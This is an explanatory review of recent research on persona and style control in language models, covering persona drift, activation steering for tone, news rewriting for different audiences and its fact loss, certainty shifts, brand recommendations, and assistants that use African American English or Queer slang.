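A persona that works in one prompt may stop working when a developer rephrases it or switches to another model. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both changes. They measured which answers the models chose, not how they wrote, so the results are only indirect evidence about tone.

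Each prompt had one statement about a person, such as "You accept moderate risk", then a situation and two options, A and B. Zhou and colleagues calculated the log odds, z = log p(A) − log p(B), from the model's probabilities for the two options. The effect of an attribute is the change in z when only that attribute's value changes. Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.8 for a cautious person and 0.5 for a bold one. The log odds are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the effect is 1.39.

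They did this for 57 attributes, from age to exercise habits, in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each pair was one model before and after some or all of its assistant training. They expressed the change in each effect after training as a multiplier, so an effect that grew from 1.39 to 2.78 had a multiplier of 2. Then they tested whether multipliers learned in one setting could predict effects on new questions in another.

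Multipliers borrowed from one model to predict another did worse than a single multiplier for all attributes in 40 of 42 transfers, even after rescaling to suit the new model's overall responsiveness. The loss was statistically clear in 29 of those transfers. A more flexible adjustment removed the clear losses but brought no clear gain.

To test the effect of wording, Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt from a plain persona statement to a third-person profile of "the respondent". Learning new multipliers worked better than rescaling the old ones in all six pairs they tried. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old multipliers were still useful in four of the six. The correlation between old and new multipliers was misleading. It could reach 0.97 or more simply because nearly all of them shared a common average, and it fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once that average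 was removed.

A trait statement inside a full profile of an invented person had only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect it had alone, at least in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. If style works the same way, "friendly" may do little as one line in a long description of a salesperson. Nobody has shown that it does, and the models were small, but retesting a persona after a rewrite takes little effort.

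### Personas that fade

The dialogues with the salesperson ended after ten turns, but personas tend to fade in longer conversations. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and a vampire, for more than 100 rounds. As the conversations went on, an LLM judge rated the models lower on style, knowledge of the character's background and staying in character. The models' answers also became more like the ones they give without a persona.

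The decline was steeper when users wanted practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they interviewed the character about itself. This is a problem for a shop assistant, because nearly all its users want practical help. The models still had the persona instruction, since it stayed in the system prompt and the dialogues were well within the length each model can process. But the full test was longer than 99.99 per cent of the real chats in a large collection, so most users would see only the early part of the decline.

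Styles that clash with an assistant's usual manner drift back towards it. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), sarcastic personas became milder over 100 turns, especially in DeepSeek and GPT, while cold personas became warmer in all three models tested. The usual manner can also drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked it through models' internal activity and found that it moved only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, but much further when users talked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI is self-aware.

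The obvious way to keep a model from drifting out of its persona is to remind it of that persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. The model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and four models scored the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

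| Reminder | Final score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Short, general reminder | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22 to 27% |
| Full persona repeated | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35 to 38% |
| Instructions about the behaviours that had drifted | 18.9 | 87% |

The rates cover the period after the eighth turn, when reminders could begin to work. Even with the best method, scores ended well below the starting 26.6, mostly because the persona had already faded before the first correction. The 87 per cent is also somewhat inflated, because the model that wrote the specific instructions was given scores for individual symptoms, and Leins and colleagues measured success on the same symptom scale. The timing of reminders mattered less than their content. Reminders triggered by signs of drift did no better overall than reminders on a fixed schedule.

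A reminder may be enough when the aim is only to recover a model's normal assistant voice. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a reminder largely restored that voice in long coding sessions across 23 models. The models continued a session that Claude had generated, so the comparison doesn't show how far each would drift in its own conversations.

Some evidence also shows great stability, though it concerns identity. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), Fraile Navarro tested an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5. When the software put the persona in the system prompt on every turn, the agent stayed Paul in all 46 tests. When the software sent the persona only on the first turn and then ran automated status checks, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, for example by treating Paul as someone else. None of 20 sessions went wrong after the agent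 had a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, even without the persona in the system prompt.

These sessions were short, and Fraile Navarro did not measure the agent's writing style. An agent may well keep answering to its persona's name long after it has stopped writing in that persona's style. When a persona disappears, the first thing for developers to check is whether the software is still sending the persona instructions to the model.

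### Matching the style to the user

An assistant could choose a style for each user instead of keeping one fixed persona. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) piloted this idea in *PersonaFactory* while building a large collection of training conversations with invented users. Each user's profile covered their background and typing habits, such as writing everything in lowercase.

They wrote 12 response styles for the assistant, from compact expert prose to the relaxed talk of a knowledgeable friend. A model chose a style for each user based on their first message and a few details, such as their comfort with technology and typical sentence length. The model was not given the user's age, gender or occupation, which limits how much it could rely on stereotypes.

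In 604 conversations, an LLM judge chose which of two replies suited the user better. Replies in the matched style beat replies in a random style by 60.0 to 39.9 per cent, but tied, 49.7 to 50.1, with replies from a model that knew the user's profile and had no style instruction. A second pilot with 1,000 conversations gave almost the same result, 49 to 51. The benefit seems to have come entirely from giving the model a good profile of the user.

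The style instructions did affect the models' replies. In the second pilot, the judge recognised the intended style in 66.8 per cent of replies written with both a user profile and a style instruction, compared with 25.4 per cent of those written with the profile alone. But this one judge rated the chosen style no better suited to the user. No real users took part in the pilot, and they might disagree.

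Giving the model the user's profile cut the median reply from 521 words to 266, which complicates the comparison with an ordinary assistant. When Doan and colleagues later trained models on these conversations, the judge's preference for the tailored replies mostly disappeared or reversed once they adjusted for length, so it may have reflected brevity more than tailoring.

In the pilot, a model preserved content more reliably when it restyled a finished reply than when it wrote in the matched style from the start. Restyling kept the content the same in 96.9 per cent of cases. Replies written in the matched style from the start had the same content as the unstyled reply 37.6 per cent of the time, but two unstyled replies to the same message agreed only 44.6 per cent of the time, so most of the difference was ordinary variation. The style was a little less recognisable in restyled replies,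 at 67.1 per cent compared with 75.7 per cent for those written in the matched style from the start.

Style instructions can also make a model less likely to follow other instructions. In 200 conversations with a limit on format or length, such as at most three sentences, the model obeyed the limit 86 per cent of the time without a style instruction and 58 per cent with one. Telling it that the limits took priority raised the lower figure only to 66 per cent.

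### Steering formality inside the model

Prompts and reminders depend on how the model interprets "casual". Activation steering instead changes the model's hidden states as it writes. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer of the model uses to represent a piece of text. If casual and formal texts about the same event produce consistently different hidden states, the difference shows which way to shift the hidden states to make the tone more casual.

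Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for directions for tone in a model's hidden states, using 221 invented events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. GPT-4o described each event in four tones and for four audiences, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. To find the casual direction in a Llama model, they took the average hidden state for casual texts and subtracted the average for all four tones. They then removed any overlap with the difference between good and bad outcomes, so that making the model's tone more casual wouldn't also make the news sound better.

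While the model writes, steering replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + β × RMS(h) × a

Here a is the direction, scaled to length 1, and RMS(h) is the typical size of the numbers in h. The main test used a strength β of 50 and applied the change at layer 20.

Du and colleagues prompted a model to write a sentence in one tone while steering it towards the opposite tone. They compared each steered sentence with four others: one with no steering, one steered in a random direction, and two steered towards other tones. When the prompt asked for formal text and the steering pushed towards casual, GPT-4o picked the steered sentence as more casual in 158 of 160 comparisons. When the prompt asked for casual text and the steering pushed towards formal, it picked the steered sentence as more formal in all 160. Each set of 160 comes from only 40 prompts, but Claude Sonnet 5 gave similar judgments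 across all the comparisons, which also covered enthusiastic and restrained tones.

The direction also works on human writing. It correctly ordered 18 of 20 pairs of formal and casual sentences written by one person, compared with about 10 expected by chance. In a test of audience on 20 prompts, steering pushed text for specialists towards text for children. The steered version beat the unsteered one 18 times, but five of the 20 steered sentences had surface flaws.

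In the tone test, 150 of 152 steered sentences kept the good or bad outcome specified in the prompt. This is a fairly weak check on accuracy, because a steered train recommendation could stay positive and still omit the line about refunds. The generation tests also covered only single sentences from one small model. Steering requires access to the model's internal states, so a company that runs an open model could use it, but a ChatGPT user could not.

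## One news story rewritten for five audiences

In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) had four models rewrite the same news articles for different readers and tallied which facts remained. They also interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia about AI.

### The articles and the prompts

The experiment used 12 published articles, four each from Germany, Australia and China, half of them national and half local. The models were GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model Qwen3-32B. Each rewrote every article in its original language for five reader personas, which in the English prompts were:

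- Young people aged 16 to 24 who mainly get their news on social media.
- Radio listeners aged 65 and over, who will hear the text read aloud.
- People who read English as a second language at level B1, an intermediate level on the European scale.
- Residents of a small town in the Darling Downs, a region of Queensland.
- Specialists who already know the subject well.

Under the plain prompt, the model had to adapt the article for the audience in 120 to 180 words, or 250 to 350 characters in Chinese. The stricter prompt had the same length limits but allowed changes only to the form, meaning "length, wording, tone, examples and order". The model had to preserve the facts, who said what, how certain each statement was, who was responsible for what, and the balance between positions. Each model wrote one version for every combination of article, audience and prompt, which makes 12 × 5 × 2 =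 120 versions per model and 480 in all.

### Choosing the essential facts and checking for them

Claude Opus 5.5 first split the 12 articles into 342 units of information. A researcher then picked the units a reader needs to understand the story, and settled the final list with a journalist. The list has 31 units, two to four per article, including central claims, important figures, qualifications and opposing views. Another researcher and journalist might well have chosen a slightly different list.

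With 40 versions of each article, Yu and colleagues had to decide 1,240 times whether a version had kept a unit. They used a small language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. It compared the unit with each sentence of the version and with the whole version, and gave a probability each time. The unit counted as kept if the highest probability was at least 0.4. If the unit were "this ticket is non-refundable", a version with "you won't get your money back if you cancel" should pass, despite the different wording.

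They had begun with a threshold of 0.5 and compared 103 of the software's decisions with their own. The decisions agreed 88.3 per cent of the time, and in most of the disagreements the software had missed a fact that people could find in the text. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raised agreement to 91.3 per cent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because they chose the threshold using these 103 decisions, agreement on the others may be a little lower.

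An LLM judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, separately rated how badly omissions had damaged each version. The worst score, 2, meant the main idea had changed.

### The Jaccard distance between two versions

Two readers may each get three quarters of the essential facts and still miss different ones. To measure this, Yu and colleagues used the *Jaccard distance*:

D(A, B) = 1 − |K<sub>A</sub> ∩ K<sub>B</sub>| / |K<sub>A</sub> ∪ K<sub>B</sub>|

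K<sub>A</sub> is the set of essential facts kept in version A, and K<sub>B</sub> is the set kept in version B. The top of the fraction counts the facts in both versions, and the bottom counts the facts in at least one.

An invented article about a new rail timetable has four essential facts: it starts in June, fares will rise, one station will close, and the rail union opposes the closure. The version for young readers keeps the first three. The radio version keeps the start date, the closure and the union's opposition. Two facts appear in both versions and all four appear in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If both versions had left out only the union's opposition, the distance would be 0, although neither audience would learn about the dispute. A low distance therefore means that the audiences get mostly the same facts, but not necessarily all the essential ones.

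The real articles had so few essential facts that a single difference between versions can change the distance a lot. If an article has two essential facts, and one version keeps both while the other keeps one, the distance is 0.5.

### What the versions kept and lost

None of the omissions in the 480 versions altered the main idea, according to gpt-oss-120b, and human reviewers agreed with it on all 40 versions they checked. Some versions did leave out essential facts, however. The table gives the percentage of essential facts that each model kept, and the average distance between versions of an article for different audiences.

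| Model | Plain prompt | Stricter prompt | Both prompts | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 77.8 | 82.8 | 80.3 | 0.212 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.2 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 0.240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.6 | 79.9 | 76.7 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.4 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 0.292 |

The stricter prompt added between 2.8 and 8.9 percentage points. Each model made only 155 decisions per prompt (31 facts for five audiences), so Qwen's gain comes to about four decisions. There are no confidence intervals, and each model wrote only one version for each prompt and audience, so the ranking of the models could easily change in a repeat. But all four models improved, which suggests that the stricter prompt helps a little.

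Each model had a different pair of audiences whose versions differed most. The pair was older listeners and B1 readers for GPT-6 Luna (0.326), B1 readers and specialists for Gemini (0.323), and young people and the Queensland town or its local equivalent for Qwen (0.410). Gemini's versions for young and older people were the closest of all, at 0.125, while Qwen's were 0.257 apart. These figures don't show that every model withheld the same kind of fact from people reading in a second language, which would be worrying.

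One German article reported on a plan to turn vacant buildings into affordable housing. DeepSeek's version for young readers kept the policy's aims but left out that safety requirements would stay in force. Its version for B1 readers included that fact. A young reader could reasonably wonder whether the new homes would be safe, even if every sentence was true. One interviewee described making ten short versions of a master article and checking them for factual accuracy. That kind of check could easily miss the omission.

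### How much of the loss comes from the word limit

Every prompt in the experiment named an audience and set a word limit. Yu and colleagues did not ask for a neutral summary of the same length or an audience version without a limit, so they can't separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the word limit. There is some indirect evidence, though.

The word limit can't have forced all the losses, because the stricter prompt kept more facts within the same number of words. No article had more than four essential facts, which would fit into 100 words at 25 words each. More likely, the limit makes the model leave something out, and what it leaves out differs from what the journalist would.

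The distances also suggest that versions for different audiences tended to lose the same facts. If a model kept each fact with probability p, independently for each audience, two versions would both keep a given fact with probability p², and at least one would keep it with probability 2p − p². The expected distance would then be 1 − p²/(2p − p²), or 1 − p/(2 − p). For GPT-6 Luna, with p = 0.776, this gives 0.37, but the actual average was 0.24. For the four models, the formula gives 0.33 to 0.45, compared with actual averages of 0.21 to 0.29. This overlap would be expected if much of the loss came from shortening, with the less prominent facts cut first whoever the reader is. The argument is rough, because software that overlooked the same fact in every version would produce the same pattern.

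Research on summaries suggests that a longer limit might help some models more than others. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, had models summarise long passages at increasing lengths. GPT-5.2 wrote multiple-choice questions on each passage, ranging from its main points to its details, and GPT-4.1 mini answered them using only the summary. The share of wrong answers measured how much information was lost. In summaries under about 300 words, small models lost about as much as large ones. Larger models generally made better use of extra words, while smaller ones stopped improving above about 500 words. Some longer summaries led to more wrong answers, perhaps because they contained contradictions or invented details.

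In *Gavel* (2026), a test of summaries of 100 legal cases, models were more likely to omit key information than to invent it. Within a model family, summary length explained only a small part of the differences in quality. A higher word limit might therefore preserve fewer facts than one would hope. A direct test would be to give a model the same article and word limit several times, with and without naming an audience.

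### Form and meaning

Yu and colleagues' interviewees were generally willing to let AI handle a story's form, which they took to include its language, length, format and tone, but they wanted journalists to keep control of its meaning, including the factual claims and the stance. One journalist described using Taylor Swift as the example for younger listeners and Metallica for older ones in a story about music and recovery from surgery, a change that can leave the medical finding intact.

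In practice the two are hard to separate. A producer at a public broadcaster compared "they opened their shops again" with "they could open their shops again". The second differs by only one word and a verb ending, but it suggests that something had been stopping the shopkeepers. Another journalist said that shortening a report for social media could drop important context or add the adapter's own interpretation. The stricter prompt has this problem because it counts length as form, and a model can't cut a full article to 150 words without removing some of the article's content.

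A model's help with wording can also change the position a writer takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, extensive use of a model led to a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that stayed neutral on their topic.

The interviewees mostly described what they expected from AI versions for different audiences, because few had much experience of them. One manager pointed out that nobody could read a thousand versions of a story. Review also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act normally requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but makes an exception if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility. Yu and colleagues argue that newsrooms should check the adapted versions for essential information, rather than only approve the original article.

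*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes how to build such a check into a chatbot. The system removes irrelevant details about the user from the question, gets a core answer, adapts its style, and then checks that the content is intact. Doan and colleagues similarly found that restyling a finished reply nearly always preserved its content. For news, the original article can serve as the core answer, so the check is the main addition needed.

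However, readers may prefer rewrites that are less faithful to the original. In *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026), ten people rated passages from eight books and two kinds of rewrite. Adapting only the style raised satisfaction from 3.43 to 3.51, while adding context such as fuller scenes and emotions raised it to 4.27, with a small loss of fidelity. This was a very small pilot. Extra detail is also harmless in a novel but could be made up in a news story, so training a news model on reader satisfaction might make it less accurate, as can happen when developers train a model to be warmer.

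### How certain a statement sounds

The stricter prompt also prohibited changing how certain statements were. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models preserve certainty when rewriting. Unlike the news experiment, their study included a comparison with plain rewriting. Five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings, once as a plain paraphrase and once as if reporting the finding in *The New York Times*. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4 mini compared each rewrite with its original, in both orders, and judged which expressed more certainty. In a check with 129 people, its judgments were closer to the consensus than the average person's.

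| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The figures show the percentage of rewrites that changed how certain the sentence sounded. Even plain paraphrases often changed it. Writing for a newspaper made such changes more common in all five models, while writing for patients made them less common in four. So the audience can make a model more or less careful. Newspaper style probably encourages confident verbs such as "discovered". Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though on the science sentences GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about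 equally often. Differences in length did not fully explain the changes.

Belem and colleagues also tried telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. With all three instructions, the average rate of change in news style fell from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent, a partial improvement like the one from the stricter news prompt. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common, but that balance doesn't help someone reading a sentence that changed.

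### Readers described as neurodivergent

Words like "maybe" and "might" also become rarer when a prompt describes the user as neurodivergent, a term that covers conditions such as ADHD, autism and dyslexia. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, put 24 questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some asked for help with planning or for technical explanations, and others described distress or asked how to seem more normal. The models answered with no system prompt, with a profile of the user, or with the profile and four instructions on how to adapt. There were four profiles and 576 responses in all.

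Without a system prompt, the answers averaged about two softening words each, such as "maybe", "perhaps", "might" or "could". With a profile, the average fell below 0.5, with or without the instructions. The answers also gained about one emoji each and became longer, by an average of 22 per cent with the full instructions.

The count doesn't show how many claims became more certain. Changing "you could start with the easiest task" to "start with the easiest task" only makes the advice more direct, but changing "this might be caused by poor sleep" to "this is caused by poor sleep" makes the claim stronger and possibly false. Comparing pairs of sentences, as Belem and colleagues did, would help tell these cases apart.

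It is also unclear whether the label itself caused the change. The profiles also stated how the user liked to communicate and what tone of coaching they preferred, and one was called "Autism-direct". A model that dropped "maybe" for this user may have been following a request for directness. Gupta and Buryi did not test the label without the preferences, and they used no human raters, so it is not known whether neurodivergent readers would prefer the result.

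The profile changed the wording of the answers much more than it changed how far they encouraged people to hide their traits. One question came from someone whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" and who wanted to act more normal. Without a system prompt, both models gave tips for behaving like everyone else in meetings. With the full instructions, which forbade advice to "seem normal", both rejected that aim and suggested working out what the boss meant. Two LLM judges scored the answers for encouraging people to hide their traits, and the scores fell by 36 to 44 per cent with the full instructions but hardly moved with the profile alone. A developer who wants different advice should therefore ask for it in the prompt, because describing the user may change only the style.

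### Different shoppers, different brands

When people ask a language model what to buy, describing themselves can change what it recommends. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked models with web search to recommend products, such as the best software for managing customers. Each question began with a sentence like "I'm a [persona description]". The ten personas included the founder of a one-person American company, a purchasing executive at a large company, a small-business owner in London and a finance manager in Germany.

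They used eight questions and ran each combination ten times. GPT-5.4 mini answered all eight at two levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered four, for 2,000 runs in total. A brand counted as recommended only if two LLM judges both classified it that way. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity (1 minus the Jaccard distance) between sets of recommended brands.

| Model | Same persona | Different personas | Difference |
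|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | 0.467 | 0.346 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 0.505 | 0.343 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.424 | 0.222 | −0.20 |

All three differences are statistically clear, but the sets also differed a lot when the persona stayed the same. For GPT-5.4 mini at high effort, the distance was 0.495 within a persona and 0.657 between personas, so about three quarters of the distance between two kinds of shopper would also appear if the same shopper asked twice. The proportion is similar for the other two settings. The news experiment has no such baseline, and some of the distance between its audience versions would presumably also appear between two versions for the same audience.

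The same-persona figures compare two sets of five runs, while the figures for different personas compare sets of ten. Larger sets usually overlap more, so the persona may have a somewhat larger effect than the table suggests.

Recommendations of market leaders were fairly stable across personas, with a distance of 0.20 to 0.29. For mid-market brands, the distance was 0.39 with Claude and 0.67 to 0.75 with GPT-5.4 mini. Some of this distance must come from variation between repeated runs with the same shopper, but Jack and colleagues had too little data to say how much for each group of brands. They also had too few recommendations of small specialist brands to give a figure for them.

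Many of the changes may be useful. It makes sense to tell a German finance manager about lexoffice, a German accounting product, and a British business about the payroll software BrightPay. But the audit did not test whether the recommendations suited the shoppers better. It also varied facts about the shopper, not the tone of the answer, so it can't show whether asking for a friendlier reply would change which brands the models recommend. The prompts didn't tell the models to favour a brand, unlike the instructions for a chatbot that promotes sponsored products.

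Jack and colleagues, who work at a company called Unusual, use the results to advise brands to write separate web pages for each kind of buyer. If brands do this, the recommendations may depend even more on how shoppers describe themselves.

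## Assistants that use African American English or Queer slang

People's writing can suggest which community they belong to, and an assistant could reply in the same *sociolect*, a way of speaking associated with a social group. African American English, which many Black Americans speak, is a sociolect with its own grammar. Queer slang is a looser collection of words and phrases from LGBTQ+ communities and drag performance, many of them borrowed from African American English. Under audience design, we would expect speakers to shift towards their listeners, but adopting a listener's own sociolect can come across as friendly or mocking.

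### Matching a community's style

For *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities of lower and upper socioeconomic status. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text and compared the models' completions with the originals on 94 measures, including Biber's 67 linguistic features. One prompt asked only for a completion, another also asked for the same style, tone and diction, and a third added the writer's socioeconomic status.

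Asking for the same style made little difference. On Reddit, the upper-status writers used longer words, but without the status label the models used words of similar length for both communities. With the label, all four models exaggerated the difference, using shorter words than the real lower-status writers and longer words than the real upper-status ones. Sometimes the label pushed a model in the wrong direction, as when Mistral and Qwen wrote longer posts for upper-status people, whose real posts were shorter. The paper describes the typical result as "approximation or caricature".

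Bassignana and colleagues inferred status from what people wrote about, using topics such as poverty and benefits for the lower group and hobbies such as golf and sailing for the upper group. A post about an unpaid bill will probably contain "I" more often than a post about golf clubs, so topic may explain part of the difference between the communities. They also report that models match upper-status style better, but that result comes from one model, Gemma, given 80 words of context.

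A second kind of test asks whether a reader can tell who is supposed to be writing. In *ExpressivityBench* (Tint, Sagar and colleagues, 2026), a model might write a blog post that conveys the author's age group without stating it, and a grader then picks the age group from a list. The score is

N = I(s; ŝ) / H(s)

where s is the trait requested in the prompt and ŝ is the grader's guess. H(s) is the uncertainty about the trait before anyone reads the text, and I(s; ŝ) is how much of that uncertainty the guess removes. A score of 0 means that the guesses carry no information, and 1 means that they settle the matter.

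The models conveyed emotion well but did worse than human writers at conveying social identity. Identity is hard to detect even in human writing, since real blog posts scored only 0.30 for the author's age and 0.18 for gender. A crude stereotype could also score higher than a realistic text because it makes the identity easy to guess, so a high score doesn't always mean good imitation.

### Stereotypes in generated African American English

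In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three small or older models write life stories in the voice of an African American man or woman from a particular city. They asked for a natural, conversational account of everyday life and didn't mention hardship. In the ten stories they read from each model, they often found single-parent homes, poverty, gangs, and escape through basketball or the military. Some stories also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people.

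This was an informal reading, and nobody counted how often real interviewees raise the same subjects. But each model's stories were also very similar to one another, even repeating phrases, which suggests that the models were drawing on a stock character.

The grammar was off too. The table compares the stories with real interviews, in sentences per 10,000 that contain each feature.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
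|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Multiple negatives ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual "be" ("He be doing too much") | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

Gemma and Llama overused "ain't", probably the best-known feature of the three, and underused the other two. Habitual "be" in the example means that he is always doing too much, not that he is doing too much now. A writer who knows the dialect only by reputation could easily miss this distinction.

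GPT-4o-mini may have used so little African American English because the interview prompt contained no instruction to use it. Gemma came closer to human writing with a separate prompt for tweets in African American English. It used habitual "be" in 36 sentences per 10,000, compared with 44 in real tweets.

Better prompts can produce better imitations. For *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues gave three models two to five authentic examples of African American English and had them continue real interviews and tweets. Black Americans then rated the continuations on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

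Raters gave the models' interview continuations higher average scores (0.85 to 1.01) than the real ones (0.39) for sounding like something a Black American would say, but only GPT-4o-mini's lead was statistically clear. Raters mostly disagreed that the text mocked the dialect, except for Llama's tweets, which averaged 0.14, compared with −0.79 for the real tweets.

These results suggest that models can produce more than caricatures. But text that sounds more typical of a group than its members do may be overdone, and Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers could find the models' version excessive. One rater strongly agreed that a passage by Mixtral, which spelled "for" as "fo'" and "to" as "tuh", was mocking. The models were writing as interviewees, so the ratings don't show how people would feel about an assistant that talked to them this way.

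### Twenty questions about two videos

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested assistants that used these sociolects with 498 Black American speakers of African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ speakers of Queer slang. Participants had to say that they used their sociolect often and understood it well. The researchers expected them to rely more on an assistant that used their own sociolect, and to trust and prefer it.

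Each participant watched clips from two videos that psychologists use to show how much viewers miss. In one, people pass basketballs while someone in a gorilla suit walks through. In the other, clothes and scenery change colour during a card trick. After each clip, participants answered ten questions about details, such as the number of bounce passes or the colour of the woman's watch. A separate group had rated these questions difficult, so most participants had a reason to want help.

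Participants got suggestions in standard English from one assistant for one video, and in their own sociolect from a second assistant for the other video. The order varied between participants. GPT-4 had written the sociolect versions in advance, so participants did not chat with a live model.

| Participants | Standard English | Sociolect |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | Of course, I think it's… | Fa sho, I feel like it's… |
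| African American English | Of course, I'm fairly certain it's… | Fa sho, kinda certain it's… |
| African American English | Hello there, I'm somewhat confident it's… | Yo, I'm kinda sure it be… |
| Queer slang | Hi friend, I'm fairly certain it's… | Hi henny, I'm fairly certain it's… |
| Queer slang | Yes, absolutely! It seems likely it's… | Yasss queen! It seems likely it's… |

Each suggestion contained only opening words and no answer. Participants chose between using the assistant's response and working out the answer themselves. The instructions said they would gain points for relying on a correct response, lose points for relying on a wrong one, and score nothing for answering alone, but nobody calculated any points. Reliance was the share of suggestions that a participant accepted.

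Participants couldn't see the answer to judge whether it was plausible, so they could judge only the wording. This made the experiment less realistic, because people normally see an answer before deciding whether to use it. The experiment also can't show whether relying on either assistant was a good idea, since there were no answers to check.

After each video, participants rated the assistant on seven-point scales. For trust, they rated how honest, trustworthy, dependable and reliable it was. Ratings of *social presence*, the sense of being with someone, included human warmth and sociability. Participants also answered a single question about how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they had felt, which measured frustration.

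### How the two groups responded

The analysis covers the 399 African American English speakers and 406 Queer slang speakers who said the sociolect assistant "definitely" used their sociolect and the other assistant did not use it at all. The figures in brackets are effect sizes in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

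| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher with standard English (0.12) | No clear difference (0.08) |
| Trust | Higher with standard English (0.19) | No clear difference (0.03) |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (0.20) | No clear difference (0.07) |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (0.22) | Lower with standard English (0.25) |
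| Social presence | No clear difference (0.06) | Higher with slang (0.23) |

African American English speakers accepted 72.0 per cent of the suggestions in standard English and 68.4 per cent of those in African American English. With ten suggestions from each assistant, the difference is about one acceptance for every three people. Their stated preference was much stronger, with 69.9 per cent choosing the standard-English assistant (d = 0.43). An assistant's style may therefore have only a slight effect on what people do, even if most of them reject it when asked.

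Queer slang speakers accepted 71.2 per cent of the suggestions in standard English and 68.7 per cent of those in slang. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on standard English, but the 2.5-point gap among Queer slang speakers could be due to chance (p = 0.085). It is also only about one percentage point smaller than the other group's gap, so the experiment gives little evidence that the groups differed in reliance. They did differ in preference, with Queer slang speakers almost evenly split (50.5 per cent chose standard English).

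Individual participants had preferences even where their group was evenly split. In both groups, participants accepted about 73 per cent of suggestions from the assistant they preferred and 67 per cent from the other. The averages for Queer slang speakers therefore combine people who leaned towards the slang with people who leaned away from it.

Users also felt a stronger social presence with the slang assistant, but they found it more frustrating and did not trust it or rely on it more. A developer who measured only social presence would have concluded that the slang was a success.

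### Reasons for liking or disliking the imitation

Basoah and colleagues also asked participants to explain which assistant they preferred, and sorted the explanations by theme. The counts for each theme include the people left out of the ratings.

Many people enjoyed the sociolect. Queer slang speakers expressed positive feelings about the slang assistant in 156 comments, including "I enjoy being called diva!" African American English speakers were less enthusiastic, but they described their sociolect assistant as relatable or familiar in 44 comments. One person wrote that "her answers felt more like me talking".

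Some participants objected to the quality of the language. "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly," one complained, and participants called the slang exaggerated in 34 comments. Another thought the assistant sounded like a straight person trying to write a gay character. In the African American English group, participants called the language unnatural in 17 comments and treated it as a joke in 13.

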